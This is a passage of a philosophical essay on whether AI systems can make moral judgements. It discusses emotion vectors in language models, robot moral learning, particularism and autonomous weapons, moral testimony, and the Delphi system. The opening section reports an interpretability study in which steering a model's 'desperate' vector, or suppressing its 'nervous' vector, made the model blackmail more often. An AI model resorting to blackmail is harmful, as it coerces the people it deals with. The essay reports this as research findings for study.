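So the vectors have part of the functional role of emotions as well as representing them. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions", which they say do not imply any subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the assistant, a user or a fictional character. In Cowan's terms, the model has a representation of the situation and something like an evaluation and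 a motive. It has no bodily symptoms, such as a dry mouth, and whether it has the unpleasant feeling remains open. The second premise is still unproven, but nothing in this study refutes it.

None of these experiments tested whether the vectors improve moral verdicts. Pushing the model towards "desperate" made it more willing to blackmail, which suggests that its functional emotions can mislead it as badly as real ones mislead people. But when the researchers suppressed "nervous", the model also blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations, whereas it normally showed some concern about the ethics even when it went ahead. Perhaps something like anxiety was helping it to take the wrong seriously. A tester could investigate this kind of influence by suppressing "angry" or "guilty" while the model judges the tyre-slashing and its variants. If the model then stopped distinguishing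 between the neighbour's car and the man's own, the vector would be playing part of the role that sentimentalists give to indignation. If it only condemned everything more mildly, the vector would be affecting only the tone of its verdicts.

### A robot with something at stake

Some researchers think a language model's emotions fall short because it has no body to protect. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes building moral robots by starting with a "physiology". Each robot would have simulated hormones and internal variables that it must keep within limits, so that some things are good or bad for the robot itself. It would then learn by living among people. In the paper's basic scenario, the robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should feel something like anger or compassion,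 work out who caused the harm, and reproach or stop the attacker. This requires seven abilities, including learning from other agents' emotional reactions, predicting the results of actions, and telling whether stepping in would help or hinder someone's goals.

The emotions in their model are simple. A robot hopes when it expects something good and fears when it expects something bad. If the good thing fails to happen it is frustrated, and if the bad thing fails to happen it is relieved. How pleasant its state is overall is then

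V = hope − fear + relief − frustration.

Shame and pride are the social versions of fear and hope. Shame is the expectation of scorn or punishment, and pride is the expectation of praise.

Balkenius and colleagues offer only an outline, but they think it could lead to robots that feel guilt and compassion. But a variable called "fear" does not show that a robot is afraid, any more than the word "terrified" shows that a language model is. Even if the robot did feel shame, it would learn to be ashamed of whatever people punish, and among people who admired cruelty it would learn to be proud of being cruel. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different upbringings to have different moral values and suggest comparing them, but a comparison helps only if somebody can already tell which robot has learned well. The best part of the proposal is that the robot learns from how the other agent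 is affected, including the victim's cry, and not only from praise and blame. This gives it some evidence of harm that its community's opinions do not control.

### Second-hand knowledge and Lazar's question

Even if both premises are true, an unfeeling machine might learn what is wrong from people who feel it, provided that moral testimony can pass on knowledge. Whether the machine could use that knowledge depends on whether it has moral concepts.

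Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that having moral concepts does not require consciousness. You can know something about pain only by feeling it, but you can know a great deal without feeling it: that people in pain want it to stop, how it changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one ought to do about pain. Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that reads the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but she cannot grasp why red affects people's moods as it does. Semler replies that this sets the standard too high, because the woman can learn how colours affect people and it is implausible that she lacks the concept of red altogether.

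Semler also argues that an agent can respond to moral reasons without consciousness. Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slow one that will injure nobody. He has to notice the injury, treat it as a reason against the quick way, and choose differently because of it. None of these steps seems to require a feeling. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what its actions do to others. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz could reply that we understand this by extending what we know of our own suffering to the octopus. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative.

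Sentimentalists can accept much of this. Semler's agent has to know that injuries count against a route, and sentimentalists will say that people first learned this by feeling it. An agent that uses the knowledge without feeling anything is not a counterexample to their view, just as a deaf historian of music doesn't show that music could have begun among the deaf.

In the Cosmos Institute essay, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI system that feels nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He also asks whether it would support sentimentalism if such a system's verdicts turned out to depend on functional equivalents of emotion. He leaves both questions open.

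The answer to the first question depends on what the sentimentalist claims. If he says that every competent moral judge must feel something, one unfeeling competent judge refutes him. If he says only that basic moral knowledge comes through emotion, a language model can't refute him, because it learned from the writing of people with emotions. Refuting him would take a competent system that had learned from no human moral responses, and nobody has built one. A weaker test is possible with the models we have. Through his horror, Tolstoy came to know something that contradicted his own theory. If a model could likewise find a real moral mistake that nearly all its sources had made, without just applying their other judgements more consistently, its knowledge would no longer look second-hand.

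On Lazar's second question, functional emotions in a model would be weak evidence for sentimentalism. A system that learns to predict what angry and ashamed people write will probably acquire something that works like anger and shame, whether or not anyone has ever learned what is wrong through those emotions. It would be better evidence if removing these functional emotions made a model's moral verdicts on unfamiliar cases less accurate without impairing its other reasoning.

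## Working out a verdict from principles and facts

A person who felt nothing at the sight of the slashed tyres could still work out that the man acted wrongly. She would need a moral principle and some base facts:

1. It is wrong to destroy other people's property without their consent.
2. This man destroyed his neighbour's tyres, and the neighbour had not consented.
3. So this man acted wrongly.

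If the principle and the facts are true, the verdict has to be true too. A computer can easily make this inference, and anyone who doubts the verdict knows where to look, since either the principle is false or somebody got the facts wrong. A flash of indignation has no such parts to inspect. (How anyone knows the principle is a further question. Intuitionists would say that at least some principles are self-evident.)

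This principle is false. If kidnappers are about to use the neighbour's car, the man may slash the tyres without asking. We can replace it with the weaker principle that destroying other people's property always counts against an act, but then the conclusion is weaker too. It follows only that there was a reason against slashing the tyres, which is true even when slashing them was right.

### A promise and an urgent need

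Ross's principles are of this weaker kind. Bedke lists seven pro tanto duties that Ross recognised: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid harming people.

Suppose you have promised to help a friend move flat. As you leave, your downstairs neighbour falls, breaks her wrist and asks you to drive her to hospital. You know that you have a duty to keep your promise and a duty to help her, but you still don't know what to do. According to Bedke, Ross thought that your overall duty in such a conflict does not follow even from the pro tanto duties and their weights, so you have to use judgement.

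Ranking the duties to avoid this gives implausible verdicts. If promises always come first, you must leave your neighbour on the stairs to keep your promise to carry boxes. If helping always comes first, you may break a promise whenever you could do slightly more good elsewhere, which Ross thought was plainly wrong. In *Moral Particularism*, Hooker (1999) criticises the view that morality has no principles, but he lists the failure of every strict ranking so far among the reasons people are drawn to it.

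Giving each duty a fixed number doesn't help much either. Your promise weighs more if your friend has hired a van for one morning and has nobody else to help, and less if six other people are coming. Your neighbour's need weighs less if her son is already parking outside. What you need is the weight of this promise against this injury, and no general principle about promises supplies it. (If Ross meant that even these weights would leave the question open, his claim is puzzling, because there would be little left to do except compare them. It is much more plausible as a claim about the weights of duties in general.)

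### Reasons that change sides

Ross at least thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy denies that any feature works like this. On his view, called *holism about reasons*, a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all, depending on what else is true. Levine gives two of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to tell a Gestapo agent the truth willingly, even about the time of day. Returning what you borrowed is usually good, but not if you find out that the lender had stolen it.

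Dancy goes further and defends *particularism*, which holds that there are no moral principles and we have to judge case by case. *Jonathan Dancy's Particularism* (Paya, 2008) quotes a 1983 line in which Dancy describes progress from monism (one moral principle) through pluralism (many) to "particularism, the view that there are none".

Holism does not prove particularism, because a principle can mention the circumstances that matter. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism and still think that morality has a manageable number of principles. One might be that a promise counts in favour of keeping it unless someone coerced you into making it. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, considers exceptions to this principle. A promise not to harm an innocent person counts even if I coerced you into making it. A promise you freely made to kill your friend's enemy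 doesn't count, and neither does one that the person you promised has asked you not to keep, or perhaps a foolish promise to yourself.

We can cover several of these cases by saying that a promise counts unless its content is immoral. But then nobody can apply the principle without first making a moral judgement, and a machine would need some other way of making that judgement. We could also say that a promise counts unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't. Particularists accept that as a rule of thumb, because the person judging the case still has to decide whether there is such an explanation. Tsu concedes that the full list of exceptions might be finite, but he doubts that anyone could manage it.

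Particularists also have a deeper disagreement with principles. Suppose that "killing is wrong except in self-defence" gave the right verdict every time. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, a particularist would still insist that each killing is right or wrong because of its own features, not because of the principle. This matters to a theory of what wrongness is, but it wouldn't stop a machine from using the principle to track the moral features.

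### The argument from uncodifiability

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this line of thought against autonomous weapons. Many objections to such weapons concern defects that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting. They wanted an objection that would apply to every future machine. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Nobody can capture moral judgement in a finite set of rules.
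2. Machines can only follow rules.
3. So machines cannot make moral judgements.

John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) goes through their case for each premise. They rely on Dancy and especially McDowell for the claim about moral judgement. McDowell thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would eventually strike us as wrong in some cases. They can also appeal to less radical philosophers, who accept moral principles but think people need judgement to apply them.

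They say much less to defend the claim about machines, which they seem to regard as obvious. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. Similar views are still common. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents.

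Danaher objects that programmers don't have to write down moral principles. They can tell a machine to follow rules of statistical inference and let it find patterns in a large number of cases. He also mentions copying the workings of a human brain in silicon, which wouldn't require anyone to state principles either.

His objection brings out an ambiguity in the word "rule". McDowell was talking about moral rules, which a person could state and apply, such as "keep your promises unless someone coerced you". The rules in the program that runs a neural network are instructions to multiply some numbers, add them up and pass on the result, and they don't mention promises. If "rules" means moral rules, it is false that machines can only follow rules. If it means any steps that a computer can carry out, then machines do only follow rules, but the claim about moral judgement becomes that no computation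 could match a good human judge. That is far stronger than anything McDowell argued for, and the failure of codes that people have written down is poor evidence for it.

### Pleasure in kindness and in torture

A computation can succeed where a simple rule fails. If a nurse enjoys comforting a frightened patient and a guard enjoys torturing a prisoner, many people would say that the nurse's pleasure makes her act a little better, while the guard's makes his even worse.

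Suppose a machine gives each act a score, with higher scores for better acts. Let P be 1 if the agent enjoys the act and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the act is torture and 0 if it is a kindness. The simplest score adds up a weight for each feature:

S = a + wP + tT

Here a is the score of a kindness that the agent doesn't enjoy, w is the weight of pleasure, and t is the weight of torture. The nurse's pleasure counts in her favour only if w is greater than zero, and the guard's counts against him only if w is less than zero, so no value of w gives both results. Adjusting a or t doesn't help, since they are the same whether or not the agent enjoys the act. Converting the scores into probabilities doesn't help either, as long as a higher score still means a higher probability.

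Now add one more term, which makes a difference only when both features are present:

S = a + wP + tT + iPT

Pleasure now contributes w to a kindness and w + i to an act of torture. With a = 5, w = 1, t = −15 and i = −3, the scores come out as they should:

| Act | Without pleasure | With pleasure | Effect of pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Torture | −10 | −12 | −2 |

Statisticians call the last term an *interaction*. Someone who rejects holism may object that it only introduces a new feature, enjoying torture, which always counts against an act. That is a fair description, but both sides can use the same formula and disagree only about what to call its parts.

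Neural networks form such terms easily. A common type of unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If its inputs are P, T and −1, it outputs 1 when the agent enjoys torture and 0 in the other three cases, which equals PT. If the examples include enough cases of each kind, training can find a suitable weight for this unit without anyone stating a principle about pleasure.

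Because the same reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, a machine can't reliably reach the right verdict by adding up reasons with fixed weights. Any list of rules short enough to use may well fail too. This does not rule out a more complex computation.

### What survives of the argument

Moral life has many more features than pleasure and torture. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) ways, and nobody could provide a verdict on every combination. We also can't assume that features interact only in pairs. A coerced promise counts if the coercion was meant to protect someone, so whether a promise counts depends on at least three features at once. A machine would have to extend what it learned to new combinations. Even though supervenience guarantees that the base facts settle the verdict, a learner may not be able to find the pattern.

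Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern to find. People have limited minds, yet they can apply moral words to an unlimited number of new cases, so those cases must have something in common that people can recognize. Tsu replies that people may instead use *prototypes*, sets of central features that typical examples have and less typical ones only partly share. A typical lie might be deliberate, self-serving and harmful to the person deceived, while a lie about a surprise party is deliberate but neither self-serving nor harmful. Tsu borrows this idea from Paul Churchland, who supported particularism by arguing that the brain is a network of neurons and that such networks store prototypes rather than rules.

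If Churchland is right, particularism gives no reason to think that machines can't judge, though it is a reason to build them out of neural networks. Dancy suggested that such networks might help to explain how people learn right from wrong without principles. Critics had argued that nobody could learn moral concepts from examples unless the examples shared something that a principle could state. Dancy rejected this argument in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999).

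The argument from uncodifiability still works against a machine that applies a short list of principles. For trained machines, it leaves two problems. Good verdicts on common combinations of features are weak evidence that the machine will judge rare ones well, since an interaction that no example revealed could reverse the verdict. And if the machine has no list of principles, people can't consult one to predict what it will do. *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that people may need a simpler public code even if particularism is true. Dancy isn't persuaded, because he doesn't think morality is a device that people set up for a purpose. But people do build machines for a purpose, and those who have to live with them might reasonably accept a few more mistakes if they could then predict what the machines will do.

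A machine with no moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. Danaher imagines a soldier whose moral judgement is sound but who is slow and misreads situations, so that 20% of the targets he selects are morally inappropriate. He compares the soldier with an imagined weapon that cannot use moral reasons but selects inappropriate targets only 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues answer that people who fight in a war must act for the right reasons, and that being right more often is not enough. That may be a good objection to the weapon, but in making it they concede that the weapon could be more accurate.

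*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues from the design of machines, without relying on uncodifiability, that systems built to optimise a score cannot respond to norms. On this account, a moral norm is a boundary that a system must not trade away for efficiency, and respecting it takes the capacity to stop. In a sum like the one above, enough of one good can make up for any harm, but an engineer can exclude some options before the machine scores the rest, or have it stop and ask. The more serious worry is that training may not reliably produce a machine that refuses to trade such boundaries away, and people can investigate that by experiment.

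### Do good judges use rules?

Tsu's main subject is people. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman thinks that we notice what matters morally using *rules of moral salience*, which pick out things like lying, stealing and helping. Tsu replies that almost anything can matter. If you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on your date, their colour matters, but no sensible list of rules mentions shoelaces. The things on the list don't always matter, either. The pain of a blood test and a lie in a game of bluffing both have little moral importance.

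He also appeals to experience. When he has promised to meet his wife for dinner, he simply sees that he should go. He never thinks to check whether she coerced him or whether having dinner is immoral. He compares this with seeing that a joke is funny, which nobody does by applying a rule about jokes.

This is weak evidence about what goes on in his mind, since fluent speakers apply grammar without noticing it. Tsu knows that the rules might work unconsciously, and he answers with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of getting a machine to pick out what is relevant from everything it knows. In an example of Daniel Dennett's, a robot has to take a bomb off a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. It is still checking one fact after another for relevance when the bomb explodes. Tsu thinks people would get stuck in the same way if they applied moral rules with all their exceptions, even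 unconsciously. Since they don't get stuck, he concludes that they must do something else.

Tsu calls the frame problem a hurdle for AI that people don't face. But the problem arises for the robot because it checks facts one by one, and the networks that he and Churchland use to explain human judgement don't have to do that. If such a network in the brain can avoid the problem, Tsu needs another reason to think that an artificial one can't. An artificial network may still miss what matters. A tester could check for this by describing a date in two pages of detail, with the promise about shoelaces in the first paragraph and a pair of black ones in the last. A model that was good at picking out relevant facts would identify the broken promise, and it would ignore the shoelaces if the promise had been about a necktie.

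Tsu might find the further reason in what he says about "forms of life", a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein by way of McDowell. It means roughly the shared activities and responses in which words have their use. On this view, people can see that the shoelaces matter because they have grown up making promises, going on dates and letting each other down. A language model has been trained on text about these things but hasn't done them. We can test whether that prevents it from telling when a promise matters, since the idea of a form of life doesn't settle the question.

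Joris Graff argued in 2024 that artificial systems cannot have full moral sensitivity, though he made an exception for limited domains. These should be easier because there is less to consider. A program that reminds patients to take their medicine may have to consider only a few things, such as the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to refuse. Five yes-or-no features combine in just 32 ways, and a committee could discuss all of them in an afternoon. Susan and Michael Anderson have built programs that apply Ross's approach to cases in health care. But an unexpected event can widen the domain. If a patient refuses her pills because her son has been threatening her, the program faces a case that the committee never discussed.

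### Learning without stated rules

Children constantly face unexpected cases, and adults don't prepare them by listing the exceptions. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, uses their development to suggest how an artificial system might become sensitive to ethically relevant features, by which he means reliably detecting them and responding appropriately.

Railton begins with language. Infants hear a huge amount of speech, form expectations about what comes next, and pay more attention when an expectation fails. This gradually teaches them the structure behind the sounds. Many linguists once thought that children must be born with a grammar, because adults teach them so little of it. Railton thinks children learn about people in much the same way as they learn language. By the end of their first year, they use clues from the situation to tell whether someone did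 something on purpose. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is too harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason. This would be hard to explain if they only absorbed the rules adults gave them.

Artificial systems have learned a good deal of grammar from text without anyone programming it in, and Railton asks whether they could learn the ethical structure of situations by the same general methods. He doesn't think they would need human feelings for this, because a system could model what people want and give weight to it without reliving their experiences.

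Railton's students' answers to trolley problems follow a moral pattern that nobody has managed to turn into a rule. Over several years he asked large classes at the University of Michigan to answer confidentially using wireless keypads. About 80% said that one should divert a runaway trolley onto a sidetrack where it will kill one worker instead of five, but about 75% said that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Railton stresses that these polls were informal, though other researchers have found the same pattern in many countries. The rule that you may not use a person as a mere means to save others fits both majority answers, but a third case has led many of its supporters to abandon it. In this case, the sidetrack loops back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large worker on the loop. Diverting the trolley would use him as a means just as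 much as pushing the man off the bridge would.

A network trained on such answers might learn the pattern even though no philosopher can state it. Its answers would then match the students', but the pattern might be a widespread mistake. Railton admits that social learning also has a dark side, since infants start to prefer their own group as they learn more about the people around them. A machine that learned as children do could pick up the same preference.

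Railton therefore wants machines to learn the values that are best justified, rather than simply adopt people's values. In *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that people have no single value system to hand over, and that average opinion today is very different from what it was 200 years ago. Since we don't know which moral theory is true, he thinks machines should keep as far as possible to what several well-supported theories agree on. He compares this with building a robot that learns about its surroundings, which we can do without first settling statisticians' disputes about the nature of evidence.

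It is sensible for a machine to give only verdicts on which the leading moral theories agree, but this doesn't help in the cases where people most want help. All the leading theories imply that you should drive your neighbour to hospital if she is bleeding heavily. If she has only sprained her wrist and your friend is relying on you, the theories may disagree, and then the machine can only explain the disagreement.

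### Gaps that coherence may not fill

Perhaps a machine could work out the missing verdicts from the ones it already has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that true statements form a connected web, so he hopes a language model could use the truths in its training data to fill gaps and correct errors. Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that this is much less likely to work in ethics.

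Philosophers call a body of truths *systematic* if it is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradictions, and coherent, meaning that its members support each other so that we can infer some from others. Queloz illustrates this with a noughts-and-crosses board containing a single x. If you know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Similarly, someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague doesn't need a separate source to know that Prague is east of Paris.

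Queloz thinks that truths about values are much less systematic. He relies on *value pluralism*, the view, which Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams defended, that there are many distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, at least one of them is mistaken, and you should give it up. But if honesty and kindness conflict, you may have made no mistake. You have to decide which matters more in that situation, and you may have good reason to regret sacrificing the other. A model that treated every conflict between values as an error and removed it would make its picture of morality worse.

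Queloz probably goes too far when he says that truths about values can be inconsistent. "My promise is a reason to go to my friend's flat" and "my neighbour's injury is a reason to drive to the hospital" can both be true, even though they favour conflicting actions. There would be a contradiction only if it were also true that, overall, I ought to do each and ought not to do both.

His point about coherence is stronger. You may know exactly how much your promise weighs against a broken wrist and have no idea how much it weighs against a missed funeral. Moral truths have some structure, since if a broken wrist justifies breaking the promise, a broken hip does too, other things being equal. But if Dancy is right, other things are often not equal, so inferences like this soon become unsafe. Queloz says only that a lack of system makes progress harder for language models, which seems right and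 applies to people too.

A model called Kaleido represents moral conflicts openly. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and marks each of the rest as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on the context. This is useful because people often overlook something that matters. But the developers trained Kaleido on examples generated by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that its relevance score comes close to predicting whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration. If GPT-4 would not have mentioned a consideration that matters, Kaleido's other scores cannot identify it as important.

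*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that models have this weakness but explains it differently. It claims that current AI architectures are indifferent to systematic structure in any subject, so the problem Queloz noticed is not special to ethics. To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could ask a model to complete a partial description of an imaginary island's geography and a partial record of how its people settle moral conflicts. If the architecture is the cause, the model should do badly at both tasks. If Queloz is right, a capable model should be able to complete the geography but have much more trouble with the moral conflicts.

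Queloz also argues that some moral questions would remain for the person even if a machine had no gaps. "What should I do?" can be an impersonal question about which option the relevant considerations favour, and someone else can answer that. But it can also be the question you face when you already know which option they favour and would much rather do something else, and only you can answer it then. Even if you made it a policy to follow a machine's advice, you would still have to decide whether to act on it now or later, and how.

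Muriel Leuenberger concludes that the personal nature of these decisions counts against personalised moral advisers, though it could also be seen as a reason to tailor an adviser to its user's own values. Queloz replies to her in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. They disagree about how much of our deliberation we should hand over to machines, which leaves open whether a machine could correctly tell you that the boxes can wait when your neighbour is on the stairs holding her broken wrist.

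## Learning right and wrong from what people say

Children usually learn that they shouldn't break other people's toys because somebody tells them, not by working it out from principles. A language model's moral verdicts also depend on what people have said, through the text it is trained on and people's ratings of its answers. If a person can come to know that an action is wrong by being told so, perhaps a machine can acquire moral knowledge, or something close to it, in a similar way.

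### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers call this source of belief *testimony*. We constantly rely on it without objection for facts about weather and restaurants, but Curtis, in *Moral Testimony*, reports that many philosophers are uneasy about relying on it in ethics. In an example from McGrath, someone wants to know whether eating meat is wrong, asks a friend, and believes whatever the friend says. If we ask him why he believes that it is raining, "a colleague told me" is a good enough answer, but if we ask why he believes that eating meat is wrong, we expect him to give reasons.

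Other cases seem different. In one adapted from the philosopher Karen Jones, Ted and Sally are walking home from a party, and Sally says that one of the guests made her uncomfortable. She thinks he didn't respect the women there, but she finds it hard to explain why. Ted was with her all evening and noticed nothing. Karen Jones thinks that he should still trust her. Paulina Sliwa's defence of moral testimony explains why: Ted has reason to suspect his own judgement of bias, and Sally is probably better at recognising sexism. Neither reason applies to the man who asked about meat, since he can think about the question as well as his friend can. What seems wrong in his case is that he hasn't bothered to think, not that testimony can't give moral knowledge. (Someone might object that Sally only gives Ted base facts he missed, and that he draws the moral conclusion himself. But she can't list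 most of those facts, so he has to accept her verdict.)

Hills accepts that Eleanor may come to know from Mary's testimony that eating meat is wrong, but denies that this gives Eleanor moral understanding. A machine that learned only from verdicts would be in the same position. But in most text people also give reasons and answer objections, so a language model could in principle learn which considerations support which verdicts and apply them to new cases.

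McGrath's 2019 book *Moral Knowledge* starts from the more general working hypothesis that any source of empirical knowledge, including testimony, is also a potential source of moral knowledge. The hypothesis also holds that we can fail to gain or keep moral knowledge in all the ways we can fail to gain or keep empirical knowledge. Someone whose newspapers all lie about a war can't learn the truth from them, and someone who already knew it may lose her knowledge if everybody around her repeats the lies. If McGrath is right, a body of text in which nearly everyone excuses cruelty to some group could likewise keep a reader, or a model, from learning that such cruelty is wrong.

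### Could testimony be the only source?

Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, considers a more radical view, *testimonial foundationalism*. On this view, being told that an action is wrong gives you some justification for believing it, and moral beliefs have no other basic source of justification. Jones claims only that philosophers have dismissed this view too quickly, not that it is true.

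One attraction of tracing moral knowledge to testimony is that nobody doubts that testimony exists, whereas moral perception and intellectual seemings are both controversial. Jones puts more weight on an argument from moral education. Some children reach the level of highly trained adults in mathematics, but no child has written an important work of moral philosophy, and we don't ask children for moral advice. We should expect a few moral prodigies if people could learn moral truths by intuition alone, but none if they can learn them only from other people.

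The lack of child prodigies in ethics is weaker evidence than it seems. There are hardly any in medicine or history either, and doctors don't learn medicine only by being told things. Both subjects require experience of the world, as does judging what people owe each other. An intuitionist can say that a ten-year-old lacks experience of people rather than intuition. Jones finds it odd that intuitionists need such an explanation in ethics when they don't need one in mathematics, but mathematics is unusual in requiring so little experience.

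Machines offer a comparison that Jones doesn't make. A program can become an excellent chess player by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won. A program practising moral judgement alone would have no such rule for checking whether its verdict on a tyre-slashing was correct. This difference fits testimonial foundationalism, but also any other view on which moral learning needs evidence from outside the learner.

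The obvious objection to testimonial foundationalism is that the first person to make a moral claim couldn't have learned it from someone else. Jones imagines a cave dweller, Ugg, who tells another, Grugg, that it is wrong to harm fellow cave dwellers. Nobody had told Ugg this, so on this view he couldn't have known it, and it is hard to see how he could give Grugg knowledge he lacked. Jones answers with an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately, using the best evidence. Her students can learn from her that the theory is true even though she doesn't believe it. So a speaker can give others knowledge she lacks, as long as she is reliable.

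But the teacher is reliable because she relies on biologists who did know, and Ugg has nobody to rely on. Jones replies that every moral epistemology has to explain how people came to judge reliably, and that testimonial foundationalists can adopt whichever explanation works. If the best explanation is that Ugg's sympathy for injured people made him reliable, then his sympathy looks like the real source of what Grugg learned. Jones can insist that it made Ugg reliable without justifying his belief, since this account treats justification and reliability as separate. But reliability matters more to someone who wants to know whether a machine tracks wrongness.

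If a teacher can give her students knowledge of something she doesn't believe, as Lackey's example suggests, then a language model with no beliefs might give its users moral knowledge, provided that its verdicts are reliable.

Jones also discusses *justification laundering*. If I tell you, with no justification, that some act is wrong, and later hear the same claim from somebody who got it from you, testimonial foundationalism implies that I now have some justification for believing it. Jones points out that other theories have similar problems. If coherence justifies beliefs, for example, someone with inconsistent beliefs could become justified by dropping one of them at random. That is a fair defense of the theory, but laundering is a practical problem for machines. Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, as Kaleido's developers did with GPT-4's, so a baseless verdict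 can seem to have several independent sources.

### Is training on text testimony?

According to Jones, testimony justifies a hearer who trusts what someone has told her. A child whose father says she mustn't be cruel to the cat understands that he is telling her something, and she believes it because he said it. Nothing quite like this happens when a network learns to predict text. Nobody is addressing the network, and correctly predicting a lie or a villain's speech counts as much in training as correctly predicting a sincere moral judgement.

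The network is more like a historian who reads thousands of letters from a vanished town. She treats the letters as evidence rather than simply taking the writers' word, and she may end up knowing more about the town's quarrels than any of them did. But she learns most directly about what the townspeople thought was wrong, and she needs a further step to conclude what was actually wrong.

Ratings are a little closer to testimony, because raters respond to the system's own answers. But a rater who prefers an answer hasn't said that it is true, and may just like its tone.

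The best candidate for testimony is a statement that a user makes in conversation. Suppose a model reads that a man's neighbour agreed to have his tyres slashed. The model's verdict should change if the neighbour says so, but much less if only the man slashing them does. A tester could try both versions, and a model that gave the same verdict in each would be responding to the sentence regardless of who said it.

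A reliabilist mainly cares whether a system that learns from people's judgements usually reaches true verdicts, and it matters little whether its training counts as testimony. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities developed Delphi, the best-known attempt to build such a system.

### The Delphi experiment

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a system they trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that collecting people's responses to many cases could reveal the patterns in their moral judgements.

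The researchers combined four existing collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of these came from a collection of rules of thumb written by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), such as the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings. The researchers made more examples by rewording existing ones. For instance, they turned this rule into the claim that it is rude to protect other people's feelings, and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". They then trained a language model, which had 11 billion internal numbers and had already learned to answer common-sense questions, to produce the Norm Bank's answers.

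On situations from the Norm Bank that were not in its training data, Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had been trained on questions of this kind. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned a good deal about moral judgement from other text.

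Delphi also responded to context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change also matched only 74.5% of the time. The crude imitator in the tyre case, which responds only to the words "slashes the tyres", could not have done this. Examples with such details were also more useful in training, since a set that included them gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare actions seven times as large. We should expect this if morally relevant features interact.

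Delphi gave poor answers to some bizarre questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated "have the right" as a claim about how people are treated rather than how they should be treated.

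Members of the public found more mistakes. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that social media users began posting Delphi's bad answers almost as soon as a demonstration went online, and that its developers released updates to stop it from making racist and sexist judgements. Jiang and colleagues later had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public and trained a new version on the results, which rejected rights about half as often.

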